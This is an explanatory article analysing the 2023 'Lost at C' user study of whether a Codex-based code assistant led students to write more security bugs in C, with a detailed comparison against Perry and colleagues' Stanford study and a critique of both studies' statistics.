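# "Lost at C": the 2023 user study of AI code assistants and security bugs in C

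## What did the study ask, and how was it run?

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) asked whether programmers who use an AI code assistant leave more security bugs in their programs than those who don't. They ran a user study in which 58 programmers, nearly all students, wrote C code with or without an assistant. They concluded that any harm was small, since the assisted group's rate of severe security bugs was at most 10% above that of the group without one.

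The assistant ran on Codex, OpenAI's 2021-2022 family of code-writing language models. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues first described the experiment in *Security Implications of Large Language Model Code Assistants* (2022), which differs from "Lost at C" in a couple of details discussed below.

### Why test the assistant with programmers?

A code-completion tool works much like autocomplete on a phone keyboard. A language model receives the text before the programmer's cursor and predicts the next token, a chunk of text about four characters long in Codex. It adds that token to the text and predicts again. After `public static void`, for instance, the likely continuation is `main`, because that sequence is so common in Java programs. The editor shows the suggestion in grey, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing.

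Nothing in this procedure aims at security. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that the model produces the most likely code given what came before, which need not be the best code, and that the public code it learned from contains plenty of bugs. To measure the consequences, they wrote 89 short unfinished programs, each set up so that a naive completion could introduce one particular weakness. They asked GitHub Copilot, the commercial assistant built on Codex, for up to 25 completions of each, and checked the results by hand or with CodeQL, a tool that scans source code for known bug patterns. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. In the largest set of scenarios, 50% of the C programs (258 of 513) and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable.

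That 40% is a rate for situations chosen to be risky, with nobody to reject or edit a suggestion. Three of the same researchers went on to work on *Lost at C*. In the slides for an early talk on the new study, also titled *Lost at C*, Dolan-Gavitt, Sandoval and colleagues raised two objections as a hostile reviewer might: humans might spot and fix the mistakes, and unassisted humans might write bugs at the same rate anyway. I think the second objection is too easily overlooked in discussions of the 40% figure, which has no human baseline for comparison.

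*[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The second objection is the more serious, because the 40% figure has no human baseline beside it."]*

There were also reasons to expect a programmer to make matters worse. In NYU Tandon's *Award-winning Tandon researchers are exposing the flaws underwriting AI-generated code*, Dolan-Gavitt worried that the tool could reinforce the habits of people who do not think about security. The later reprint of *Asleep at the Keyboard?* in *Communications of the ACM* describes a Copilot result that supports this worry. Pearce's team placed an extra database function above the one that Copilot had to write. None of Copilot's 18 completions was vulnerable when the extra function was safe, but 17 of 18 were when it contained a bug. A student who makes one mistake may therefore get suggestions that repeat it.

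### Memory errors and the CWE catalogue

C suits a study of security bugs because it leaves memory to the programmer. A program requests a block of memory, receives a pointer (the address where the block begins) and must later release the block itself. C stores text as a run of characters closed by a zero byte, with no record of how much room the block has. The usual C compilers do little to catch mistakes here, whereas Go and Rust check for many of them. Three mistakes matter most for this study:

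- Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787): the program writes past the end of a block, or before its start. An attacker who controls the written data can sometimes take over the program.
- Use after free (CWE-416): the program goes on using a block that it has already released, which can lead to wrong values, a crash or an attacker's code running.
- NULL pointer dereference (CWE-476): the program follows a pointer that holds NULL, the value for "no address", and typically crashes.

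The numbers come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weakness types maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, which also publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous types. Sandoval and colleagues gave each bug the CWE number that fitted it best, so each CWE in their counts is one bug they found. They called a bug severe if its type, or its direct consequence, was on the 2022 list. A memory leak (CWE-401), for example, is not on the list but counts as severe because it leads to uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400), which ranks 23rd.

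### Who took part, and who dropped out

The researchers recruited from two university classes and an informal student Discord group, and offered US$50. Because two of the researchers taught the classes, only one investigator, who taught none of the participants, knew who had enrolled in the study. The researchers told recruits in advance that the study would compare two groups and might measure security. This may have made everyone more careful than usual, but it gave neither group an obvious advantage.

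In total, 105 people signed up, and the researchers randomly assigned them to the assisted or the control group. Of the 105, 47 (45%) dropped out and 58 completed code for analysis, 29 in each group.

Random assignment makes groups alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, but this applies to all 105 people assigned. The groups among the 58 who stayed are comparable in the same way only if the reasons for leaving had nothing to do with the group, and the instruction video told participants whether to expect suggestions. Weaker programmers in the control group may have given up when they would have continued with the assistant's help. The assisted group would then contain more weak programmers, making the assistant look worse than it is. If strong programmers in the control group lost interest on learning that they would get no AI, the assistant would look better than it is.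 Sandoval and colleagues don't break down the 47 who left by group, so neither bias can be ruled out. Many of the 47 may never have opened the assignment, in which case their group could hardly have mattered.

The final paper's questionnaire results offer a partial check:

| | Control group | Assisted group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 29 | 29 |
| Undergraduates | 16 | 17 |
| Second-year undergraduates | 2 | 7 |
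| Postgraduates | 12 | 11 |
| First time programming in C | 3 | 4 |
| First linked list in C | 15 | 14 |

The groups look similar except in their number of second-year students. Chance alone would split the nine second-years at least this unevenly about one time in seven, so the gap doesn't suggest a fault in how people were assigned, but it does make the assisted group slightly more junior. The questionnaire cannot show whether the groups differed in care or talent.

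The second class is "machine learning" in the 2022 preprint and "Application Security" in the final paper. This matters because students on a security course have presumably heard of buffer overflows. The preprint also has different group sizes, with 28 people in the control group and 30 in the assisted group. The two sets of tables are consistent with one second-year undergraduate moving from the assisted group to the control group. The final paper still uses the old sizes in a passage about code that failed to compile.

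### The shopping list

Participants had two weeks to write a shopping list in C as a singly linked list, a chain of nodes that each hold an item's name, price and quantity and a pointer to the next node. A program must therefore go through the first four items to reach the fifth. The assignment had 11 functions to complete. Four add, update, remove and swap items. The others turn an item into text, print the list, find the highest price, add up the cost, merge duplicates, and save and load the list. Participants received documentation and basic tests they could run themselves. They could use the internet but could not ask other students for help, and they did not have to finish every function to get paid.

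The researchers made the interface awkward on purpose. Positions count from one, where C programmers expect zero. Functions return only a success or failure code, and put their actual result in a memory location that the caller supplies:

```c
int list_cost_sum(node *head, float *total);
```

Here the function stores the total cost where `total` points. A careful programmer checks that neither pointer is NULL before using it, because the specification doesn't restrict what callers can pass in. Each missing check is a potential bug. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues called the API "The Worst Singly Linked List API" and C a "target-rich environment". This design gives a small study more bugs to compare, but makes its absolute bug rates a poor guide to those in ordinary software.

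### The assistant and the autopilot group

All participants worked in Visual Studio Code, running on a remote desktop in a web browser. According to the description of the public *Lost at C* dataset, the control group had only the editor's default hints, called IntelliSense. The assisted group also had an extension modelled on Copilot. When a participant stopped typing for 750 milliseconds, the extension sent up to 1,800 tokens of text from before the cursor to code-cushman-001, a Codex model that the researchers chose for its speed. The model returned at most 64 tokens, or roughly 250 characters, enough for a few lines.

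The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, to 0.6. The probability of picking a token with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature, so the model nearly always picks the top-scoring token when *T* is near zero. Since all participants started from the same file, many of them would have seen the same suggested code at a very low temperature.

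The extension logged each suggestion and whether the participant accepted it, and the system saved a copy of the file every 60 seconds. These records let the researchers try to determine whether a bug first appeared in a suggestion or in the participant's own typing, although the records did not include individual keystrokes.

For comparison, the researchers also produced an autopilot group of 30 solutions that Codex wrote alone, ten from each of three models. A script requested one function at a time and kept the first version that compiled. After ten failures, it left the function unwritten and moved on. This simulates a user who accepts every suggestion and checks only that the code compiles. The script also needed a comment listing the fields of a node, because the model did not receive the file that defines them. Two participants in the assisted group added the same kind of comment.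 The researchers audited only five autopilot solutions for security, all from code-cushman-001, so the security figures for this group come from a very small sample.

### How the researchers counted bugs

Automatic tools were not suited to finding the bugs. Static analysis, which inspects code without running it, missed too many bugs and raised too many false alarms. Fuzzing runs a program on random inputs until it crashes, but a crash hides any bug further along the same path, and sorting many crashes by cause is an unsolved research problem.

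Three of the authors read the code together, going through all participants' versions of one function before starting the next. They did not know who had written the code or which group that person was in. For each bug, they recorded a CWE number, a short description and the location. This took about 66 person-hours according to the estimate Sandoval and colleagues published with their data, or 60 according to the preprint.

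Reading the code as a panel let the readers settle disagreements immediately, but it produced no separate counts for measuring how consistent they were. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because during the audit the authors noticed that some files were unusually repetitive and suspected that a language model was the reason. Later measurements in the preprint found somewhat more repetition in the assisted group's files. A reader who guessed the group could have judged the code differently, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

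One function shows what the audit caught. `list_item_to_string` writes an item into a block of memory that the caller provides, in the form `2 * orange @ $2.00 ea`. A second-year undergraduate in the assisted group, who had written C before, accepted the assistant's suggestion and submitted it unchanged. The following reconstruction has the same flaws:

```c
int list_item_to_string(node *head, char *str) {
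    if (head == NULL) return EXIT_FAILURE;
    sprintf(str, "%d * %s @ $%.2f ea",
            head->quantity, head->item_name, head->price);
    return EXIT_SUCCESS;
}
```

The student's function passed the basic tests, but the auditors found three CWEs in it, two of them severe. It never checks whether `str` is NULL (CWE-476, 11th on MITRE's 2022 list). It also doesn't check whether the item's name is NULL, and C does not define what `sprintf` should do in that case (CWE-758). This bug is minor because a common C library prints "(null)". The worst bug is that `sprintf` writes the whole name regardless of its length, which can cause an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787, first on the list).

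The starting file set the maximum length, `MAX_ITEM_PRINT_LEN`, at 100. Suppose the caller provides 100 bytes and the item's name has 100 characters. With a one-digit quantity and a price such as $1.00, the other characters take 15 bytes and the closing zero takes one, so `sprintf` writes 116 bytes, 16 of them into memory that belongs to something else. The cure is to call `snprintf`, which takes a limit:

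```c
snprintf(str, MAX_ITEM_PRINT_LEN, "%d * %s @ $%.2f ea",
         head->quantity, head->item_name, head->price);
```

This version stops after 99 characters and the closing zero, cutting off the rest of the text. The two NULL bugs remain until the programmer adds a check for each pointer.

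## Did students with Codex write more security bugs?

On average, the assisted group had fewer severe bugs per line of code than the control group, but slightly more per function. It also had 45% more per participant, mainly because its members got more functions to compile.

### Functions finished

The assisted group wrote 280.9 lines of code on average, against 247.5 in the control group. It also finished more of the 11 functions and passed more tests. In their August 2023 conference talk, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues put the gain at 6-10%. None of these differences is statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

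Whole programs were hard to test because 19 of the 58 submissions didn't compile, and a broken function for adding items would make most other functions fail their tests too. Sandoval and colleagues therefore tested each function separately, alongside their own correct versions of the others. A function counts as compiling if the compiler accepts it in this setup, and as passing if it also passes the basic tests. The security results cover only functions in these two groups.

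### Security bugs per line

The study's main measure is CWEs per line, or security bugs divided by lines of code. For participant *i* it is

*M*ᵢ = (Σⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢⱼ) / (Σⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢⱼ)

where *j* runs over the 11 functions, *E*ᵢⱼ is the number of bugs in function *j*, *L*ᵢⱼ is its number of lines, and *V*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the function counts as valid and 0 if not. Suppose a student has two valid functions, one with 20 lines and one bug and the other with 30 lines and four bugs. The student's rate is 5/50, or 0.1 bugs per line. A third function that doesn't compile adds neither bugs nor lines.

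A group's rate is the plain average of its members' rates, so someone who finished one short function counts as much as someone who finished all 11.

The researchers calculated the measure four ways, for all bugs and for severe bugs only, in compiling functions and in passing ones. The assisted group's mean was lower on all four. The largest gap was 22%, for severe bugs in passing functions. None of the differences was statistically significant in an ordinary test, which could mean that the assistant had no effect or that 58 people were too few to detect one.

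### The test behind "at most 10%"

To separate these possibilities, the researchers borrowed a method from medicine. A drug trial has to show that a new treatment works, but for side effects it may be enough to show that they are not much worse than before. A non-inferiority test does this by starting from the assumption that the treatment *is* worse than the control by more than a fixed margin, and asking whether the data contradict it. With *μ*₀ for the control group's true rate, *μ*₁ for the assisted group's and *δ* for the margin in percent, the two hypotheses are:

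- Null hypothesis: *μ*₁ > (1 + *δ*/100) × *μ*₀
- Alternative: *μ*₁ < (1 + *δ*/100) × *μ*₀

Sandoval and colleagues set *δ* to 10. If the control group's true rate were 0.10 bugs per line, they would be testing whether the data rule out an assisted rate above 0.11. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the assistant as the one observed if the assisted rate were exactly 0.11.

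For severe bugs, the p-value was 0.04 in compiling functions and 0.06 in passing functions. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues list both values in their instructions for rerunning the analysis and call both comparisons significant there, but only the first is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The second p-value is higher even though the gap between the means is wider, probably because only about half of the compiling functions pass the tests, so each participant's rate is based on less code.

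Running two tests also weakens the first result. If the claim requires both results to be significant, it fails because the second p-value is 0.06. If either is enough, the standard correction for running two tests (the Bonferroni correction) lowers the threshold to 0.025, and the first p-value, 0.04, is above that. Without the correction, the largest increase that the data cannot rule out with 95% confidence is a little under 10% for compiling functions and a little over 10% for passing ones.

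Even a clear pass would not justify the conclusion in the paper's abstract that using language models "does not introduce new security risks". A bug rate 5% higher would still be within the 10% limit, and could mean many extra bugs for a company with thousands of programmers. The average over all severe bugs can also stay level while one type becomes rarer and a more dangerous type becomes more common.

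The researchers' later wording varies in strength. The 2023 talk concludes, as strongly as the abstract, that assistants "do not increase the incidence of severe security bugs" in low-level C code. In a summary on Sandoval's website, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues claim only that there are no "substantial" new risks, "at least here". Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, still calls the assistant "basically security-neutral" in this task, but adds that "no worse than control" does not mean safe, since both groups wrote many bugs.

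### When the 10% claim appeared

The 10% non-inferiority claim first appeared in November 2022, the month in which Perry and colleagues at Stanford reported the opposite result in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). The first preprint of "Lost at C", from August 2022, and the October version both reported no significant difference between the groups and no evidence that Codex increased the rate of security bugs.

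The new non-inferiority test was better suited to the question of harm, because "no significant difference" in a small study is weak evidence of no harm. But the test appeared only after the researchers had audited the code and published the group averages.

The researchers say they chose 10% because there is no accepted threshold for how much a programming tool may worsen security, and organisations will accept different amounts depending on the threats they face. They released their data so that others could try another margin, such as 5% or 20%. The data release by Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues on 12 October 2022 already included the bug database and annotated code needed to do this.

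A p-value of 0.04 has its usual meaning only if the researchers would have run the same test with the same margin whatever the data looked like. With a 5% margin, the test for compiling functions would probably have failed, and with a margin somewhat above 10%, the test for passing functions would have succeeded. Nothing suggests that the researchers tried several margins and kept the best one. But because they adopted the test after the first analysis, it can show which increases fit the data poorly without confirming a 10% limit. Confirming that limit would require a new group of participants and a margin fixed beforehand.

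### The same bugs, counted per function

The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of margin. The rows for compiling functions in the final paper's table of severe bugs per function allow a different comparison. The sums and rates below are calculated from those rows and do not appear in the paper.

| Severe bugs in compiling functions | Control group | Assisted group | Difference |
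|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bugs | 306 | 443 | +45% |
| Compiling functions | 169 | 226 | +34% |
| Bugs per participant | 10.6 | 15.3 | +45% |
| Bugs per compiling function | 1.81 | 1.96 | +8% |
| Bugs per function, same mix of functions | 1.89 | 1.96 | +4% |

The table's printed totals differ from the sums of its rows. They are 290 bugs in 139 functions for the control group and 451 in 204 for the assisted group, unchanged from the first preprint even though the rows have changed. The printed totals give 2.09 and 2.21 bugs per function, a gap of 6%, so the error doesn't change the overall conclusion. An appendix that breaks the bugs down by type supports the row sums, since its entries also add up to 306 and 443. It lists 228 compiling functions in the assisted group instead of 226, which would lower that group's rate to 1.94. The released data include a script that regenerates the main table,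 and running it would be the proper way to check all these figures.

Most of the 45% gap per participant comes from assisted participants producing more working code, an average of 7.8 compiling functions each, compared with 5.8 in the control group. Writing more functions creates more chances for mistakes, but it also completes more of the program.

The last row of the table adjusts for the difficulty of the functions. A function that removes an item from the list is much harder to write safely than one that prints the list, and the assisted group's extra functions included many of the hard ones. For example, the assisted group had 24 compiling versions of the function that updates an item, while the control group had 14. If the control group had kept its own bug rate for each function but had compiled the assisted group's mix of functions, its overall rate would have been 1.89 instead of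 1.81. The difference in mix therefore accounts for about half of the gap between the control group's 1.81 and the assisted group's 1.96.

How can the assisted group do worse per function and better per line? Two bugs in a 20-line function count the same per function as two bugs in a 10-line function, but half as much per line, so longer functions would have this effect. The averaging differs too, because the per-line measure gives every participant equal weight and the table gives every function equal weight. (Dividing the bug totals by the average program lengths would not help, since those lengths include code that does not compile.)

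Both measures count only functions that compile, and the assistant may affect which functions compile. Reweighting cannot fix this problem. Each group had 29 participants and 11 functions to write, so it could have produced 319 compiling functions. The control group produced 53% of that number and the assisted group 71%.

If a weak programmer in the control group can't get the removal function to compile, that attempt is left out of the security results. With Codex, the same person may get it to compile with three severe bugs, which raises the assisted group's bug rate even if the assistant made nobody's code worse. The bias could also run the other way, if suggestions helped people finish code that was cleaner than the rest of their work. Random assignment doesn't prevent either bias, because the selection happens after assignment. Comparing only passing functions makes the selection even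 stricter.

### Which functions and which bugs

The overall difference was small, but there were larger differences in both directions on individual tasks. According to the appendix, the assisted group had 0.88 severe bugs per compiling function for merging duplicates, against 1.67 in the control group, and 0.63 against 1.00 for finding the highest price. The assisted group did worse at updating an item (3.67 against 2.71) and adding one (3.38 against 3.05). Each rate is based on 12 to 26 functions per group, so some of the differences are surely noise. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict from such results how suggestions would affect other code.

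Sandoval gives a reason to look at each type of bug separately. Mistakes are so easy to make in C that everybody makes many, and a high bug rate in both groups can hide a difference between them. If both groups made 1.5 bugs per function by forgetting to check for NULL, and the assistant raised all other bugs from 0.3 to 0.5, the total would rise by only 11%, from 1.8 to 2.0, even though the other bugs rose by two thirds.

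Codex may have reduced one kind of severe bug while increasing others. NULL pointer dereferences made up 158 of the control group's 306 severe bugs and 183 of the assisted group's 443. That is 0.93 per compiling function in the control group and 0.81 in the assisted group. The rate for all other severe bugs combined was higher in the assisted group, at 1.15 compared with 0.88. Part of that difference comes from the assisted group's harder mix of functions, but the group still had about a quarter more of these bugs than the control group's rates would predict for that mix.

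This split was calculated after the fact, and bugs by the same person are not independent, so it is only something for a later study to test. It does show why similar averages in the two groups are poor evidence that no risk increased. The other severe bugs include out-of-bounds writes and use-after-free bugs, which are usually more dangerous than a NULL dereference.

### Suggestions as a source of bugs

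The researchers also tried to determine whether each of the 564 bugs in the assisted group's code, severe or not, came from Codex or a participant. A script compared the finished files with the logged suggestions and coloured the text by origin. Because participants often edited the suggestions they accepted, the researchers then judged the origin of each bug by eye.

"Lost at C" attributed 63% of the bugs to humans and 36% to Codex's suggestions. Humans wrote 60% of the lines and 34% came from suggestions, so the two kinds of code had nearly the same number of bugs per line.

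For one bug the researchers traced the history in more detail. The function that adds an item receives the item's name as a pointer to text that belongs to the caller. The new node needs its own copy of that text, but many participants copied only the pointer:

```c
new_node->item_name = item_name;          // copies the address
new_node->item_name = strdup(item_name);  // copies the text
```

The first version works as long as the caller doesn't change or free the text. Once the caller frees that memory, the next attempt to print the name is a use after free (CWE-416). The basic tests may not catch this, because the code behaves correctly until then.

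The finished files of 24 assisted participants contained the bug. Sandoval and colleagues searched the logged suggestions and the saved copies of each file to find where it began. In 17 cases the bug first appeared in a suggestion, and in the other seven the participant typed it first. Codex later suggested the same bug to five of those seven, which fits the earlier finding that Copilot tends to repeat flaws in the surrounding code.

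Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues summed up this behaviour in their talk by saying that users "blindly accept vulnerable suggestions", but the records are more mixed. Twenty of the 24 participants accepted at least one suggestion containing the bug, but participants also left many such suggestions unaccepted. One accepted five of the 69 they received, and still had four copies of the bug in the finished file. But not accepting a suggestion doesn't show that the participant noticed the flaw, since the extension offered new text after every short pause in typing.

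Students without Codex also often wrote use-after-free bugs. The control group's compiling functions contained 30 of them, against 57 in the assisted group. Nearly all were in the functions for adding and updating items, at rates of 0.85 per compiling function in the control group and 1.04 in the assisted group. Codex may well have made this mistake more common, but some of the 17 students who first saw the bug in a suggestion would probably have written it themselves.

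## Why did Perry et al. reach a different answer?

Most of the disagreement comes from tasks that "Lost at C" did not include. Perry et al. found their signs of harm in Python and JavaScript tasks involving encryption, digital signatures, file paths and databases. C was the only language both studies tested, and neither found a clear overall effect there. The evidence on the other tasks is also weaker than Perry et al.'s headline finding suggests.

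### Five short tasks and a prompt window

Neil Perry, Megha Srivastava, Deepak Kumar and Dan Boneh recruited 54 people for *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* Most were students at two US universities, and a few were professional programmers. The researchers randomly assigned about two thirds of them to the assisted group, which the paper calls the experiment group. After excluding people who quit or failed a simple programming question, they had 33 assisted and 14 control participants.

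Assisted participants typed a request into a separate window, read the model's answer and copied whatever they wanted into their own code. Both groups could search the web. The researchers set six tasks but dropped one, which asked participants to display a user's text in a browser, because its wording was too vague.

| | "Lost at C" | Perry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58, nearly all students (29 assisted, 29 control) | 47, about 85% students (33 assisted, 14 control) |
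| Time | Two weeks | Up to two hours |
| Language | C | Python, JavaScript and C |
| Task | One linked-list program with 11 functions | Five unrelated short problems |
| Model | code-cushman-001 | code-davinci-002 |
| Interface | Suggestions of up to 64 tokens at the cursor, temperature fixed at 0.6 | Separate prompt window, with adjustable temperature (default 0) and answer length |
| Told about security | That it might be one of the measures | That the problems were "security-related" |
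| Outcome | Security bugs per line | Each answer graded secure, partially secure or insecure |

Two of the Stanford researchers graded every answer separately, and a majority vote among three graders settled disagreements. The first two agreed well on security, with Cohen's kappa between 0.68 and 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

### Results task by task

**Encryption (Python).** Participants wrote functions to encrypt and decrypt text with a given key. The assisted group gave more insecure answers (p = 0.017). Some used trivial methods such as swapping each letter for another, and others left out the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect tampering. One participant, who had 48 years of programming experience and had taken a security class, submitted AI-generated code that used a sound cipher but never returned the tag.

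In the Python signing task, 3% of the assisted group and 21% of the control group wrote a secure function for signing a message (p = 0.039). The signature scheme, ECDSA, needs an unpredictable random number for each signature, and a poor one can expose the private key. The assistant often chose libraries whose documentation includes a warning that they are insecure. One participant used an error message to work out which library was missing, tested that the signatures were correct, and submitted the insecure code.

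**File paths (Python).** The function had to open files inside the folder `/safedir` and refuse all others. Only 12% of the assisted group did this securely, compared with 29% of the control group. The assistant's code often checked only that the path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../secrets.txt` passes that check, but `..` means "go up one folder", so the file is outside `/safedir`. A safe function works out where the path leads before checking it.

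**SQL (JavaScript).** Participants added a student's name and age to a database. In the assisted group 36% of the answers were open to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input, against 7% in the control group (p = 0.041). The difference can be a single line:

```javascript
db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")"); // unsafe
db.run("INSERT INTO STUDENTS VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age]);           // safe
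```

In the first version, an attacker can enter a name with a quotation mark that ends the text early, then add their own command. The second version sends the name separately, as data.

In Perry et al.'s C task, participants wrote code to turn a number such as 7000000 into the text "7,000,000". The security results were inconclusive overall, but the assisted group made significantly more integer overflow mistakes, where a number becomes too large for its type.

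### How strong is the evidence?

With 14 people in the control group, one person changes its percentage by about 7 points. The published p-values match those from an ordinary chi-squared test, an approximation that becomes unreliable when some of the counts are this small. Fisher's exact test calculates the probabilities directly. The table gives results from both tests. The paper does not report the exact p-values or the chi-squared value for file paths, which are calculated here from the counts.

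| Task and grade | Assisted group | Control group | Chi-squared p | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, insecure | 17 of 33 | 2 of 14 | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| Signing, secure | 1 of 33 | 3 of 14 | 0.039 | 0.07 |
| File paths, secure | 4 of 33 | 4 of 14 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| SQL, insecure | 12 of 33 | 1 of 14 | 0.041 | 0.07 |

Only encryption keeps a p-value below 0.05 in the exact test, and that result depends on how the researchers graded one participant. In the first version of the paper, from November 2022, they graded three control participants' encryption answers as insecure instead of two, which gives a chi-squared p-value of 0.06.

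The SQL result has a more serious problem. The final paper's text still puts insecure answers in the control group at 7%, but the grades in its table add up to 21%, or three people. If the table is right and the assisted group's figure remains 36%, the p-value is about 0.3. The released data should show which number is correct.

The signing gap is also hard to attribute to the assistant's choice of library. In the first version's grades, 64% of each group made the randomness mistake, although the researchers traced most of the assisted group's mistakes of this kind to the AI. The assisted group had fewer secure answers because a third of its answers didn't run, were blank or used a library that the researchers couldn't assess, compared with one in seven in the control group.

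Perry and colleagues also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a secure answer change with the assistant, adjusting for factors such as whether a participant had taken a security class. With all five tasks combined, the assistant's effect had a p-value of 0.056. After they corrected for multiple tests, the effect was not significant for any single task.

They cite the Benjamini-Hochberg method for this. For any of five tests to count as significant, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.01, or the second smallest at most 0.02, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The simple comparisons in the table above would also fail, since 0.017, 0.039, 0.041 and 0.17 are all over their limits.

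The two groups were fairly similar. About 30% of each had taken a security class, though median programming experience was six years in the control group and four in the assisted group.

So the abstract's claim that assisted participants wrote "significantly less secure code" is too strong if "significantly" is meant statistically. (The abstract for a 2023 workshop presentation of *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* omits the word, but the final paper keeps it.) The fact that four of the five tasks point the same way adds little support, because five coin tosses give at least four heads 19% of the time.

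The assistant may still have been harmful. A p-value of 0.056 is some evidence of harm, and the estimated effects are large. In the first version's regression, the odds of an acceptable encryption answer with the assistant were about a fifth of the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 97%. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a very large effect to almost none. The recordings also show how the harm can happen. Participants asked for code, checked that it worked and submitted it with the flaw still in it. It remains uncertain how much more often participants made such mistakes with the assistant than without it.

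### Confidence and trust

After each task, participants rated on a five-point scale whether their answer was secure. On every task the assisted group's average rating was higher than the control group's, even though its answers were usually worse. On the encryption task, assisted participants with insecure answers rated them 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for control participants with insecure answers. The 2.0 average comes from only two or three people.

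Assisted participants also rated how much they trusted the AI to write secure code. On all five tasks, those with insecure answers trusted it more. For file paths, their average rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. The gap for signing was about as wide, 3.5 against 1.0, but only one assisted participant had a secure answer there, so the 1.0 is one person's rating.

People who know about security may both distrust the assistant and write safer code, so the link between trust and insecure code doesn't show that trust is the cause. The finding that assisted participants overrated their answers is firmer because it compares randomly assigned groups. "Lost at C" has no comparable ratings, so it can't show whether its participants were also too confident.

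### On C, the studies roughly agree

In the first version of Perry et al.'s paper, 21% of each group wrote secure answers to the C task, while 33% of the assisted group and 36% of the control group wrote insecure ones. The regression showed that the assistant had a tiny harmful effect on C in that version and a small beneficial one in the final paper. These results are close to those of "Lost at C", where the assisted group did slightly better per line and slightly worse per function.

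Perry and colleagues made the same point when they compared the studies. They described the New York results as inconclusive, noted that their own results were mixed only for C, and argued that researchers should test several languages. In that sense, the studies' findings conflict less sharply than their abstracts do.

However, the agreement may have different causes. The Stanford participants struggled to get any C from the assistant, which kept answering in JavaScript or Go. Nobody copied its output directly into a C answer, so it had little chance to do harm. In "Lost at C" about a third of the assisted group's code came from suggestions, so that study is much better evidence about what happens when people use Codex for C.

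A third study also found that AI assistance did no harm where memory bugs were concerned. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), Asare and colleagues gave participants two problems. On the easier one, they saw no major difference in security between people with and without Copilot. On the harder one, people with Copilot tended to score higher on security. The researchers suspect that a hard problem leaves people little attention for security, so code from another source is no worse than their own. The study had only 25 participants.

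### Safe choices against constant mistakes

I think the type of task is the most plausible explanation. In the Stanford study's SQL and signing tasks, security depends largely on one choice, either how to build the query or which library to import, and in the file path task it depends on knowing an edge case. If the assistant chooses badly and the programmer doesn't know there was a choice, the whole answer is insecure. An unassisted programmer has to look for a method and may come across a warning in the documentation.

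*[Correction: the first sentence of the paragraph above should read: "The type of task is the most plausible explanation."]*

The linked list in "Lost at C" has no such turning point, and both groups left out NULL checks so often that the assistant could hardly have made the code worse. Sandoval writes that the answer "could flip" for web software, where injection and authentication bugs dominate. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), an experiment on repairing vulnerable code, likewise says the two results together suggest that the effect of AI assistants depends strongly on the task.

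One part of "Lost at C" resembles the Stanford tasks. To turn an item into text safely, a participant had to choose `snprintf` over `sprintf`. The appendix by Sandoval and colleagues lists 26 out-of-bounds writes in the assisted group's 26 compiling versions of this function, and 16 in the control group's 21. This gap is consistent with the assistant steering people towards the unsafe call. But it nearly disappears among functions that pass the tests (20 in 20 for the assisted group, 12 in 13 for the control group), and this is one comparison picked from dozens.

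The Stanford study can partly test the task explanation, because the same people used the same model and interface for all five problems. The model or interface alone therefore can't explain differences between the problems. But in the regression from the paper's first version, the gap between the assistant's estimated effects on encryption and on C could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.17, treating the two estimates as independent). Each kind of problem also appeared in only one language, so the study can't separate a weakness with databases from a weakness in JavaScript.

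### Model, settings and interface

Perry and colleagues pointed out that "Lost at C" used a less powerful model than they did. A better model could do more harm if people trusted it more and checked its code less, but neither study tested this. The New York researchers generated ten autopilot solutions with code-davinci-002, the model used in the Stanford study, but did not audit them for security. More recent evidence gives the idea little support. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) assigned 159 freelance developers to paid Gemini, free Gemini or no AI, and found no significant security difference between the paid and free versions. Those models are very different from Codex, however, and the lack of a significant difference is again weak evidence that the two versions are equally secure.

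Their point about fixed settings is harder to use as an explanation, because its most obvious form predicts the opposite result. Stanford participants who adjusted the temperature gave insecure answers less often than those who didn't, at 20% against 70% for encryption and 20% against 47% for SQL. If adjusting the settings helped, the New York participants, who couldn't do so, should have done worse.

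The default temperature might matter more, because at the Stanford study's default of 0, several people who write the same prompt can get the same bad answer. But about half of the assisted group never changed the temperature, and those who did may have been more careful programmers.

The interfaces also encouraged different habits. Asking for a whole function leaves the design to the assistant, whereas someone who accepts a few lines at the cursor has usually started on a design already. Among the Stanford participants, 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced, which is consistent with the idea that taking a whole answer unchanged is risky. But an unsafe SQL query fits easily in 64 tokens, so short suggestions don't prevent that mistake. Because the studies differ in model, settings and interface, comparing them can't show which of these mattered,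 if any did.

### Bugs per line or graded answers

The two scoring methods could give different results even for identical code. A grade shows whether an answer contains a disqualifying mistake, while bugs per line measures how many mistakes there are relative to the amount of code. In "Lost at C", functions that compiled had about two severe bugs each in both groups. Under the Stanford grading, most of these functions would count as insecure with or without the assistant, so the grades would hide almost any effect it had.

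The reverse can happen too. Suppose the unsafe SQL answer has one bug in ten lines. If an assisted participant adds 20 lines of harmless error handling, the rate falls from 0.10 to 0.03 bugs per line, but an attacker can still get into the database.

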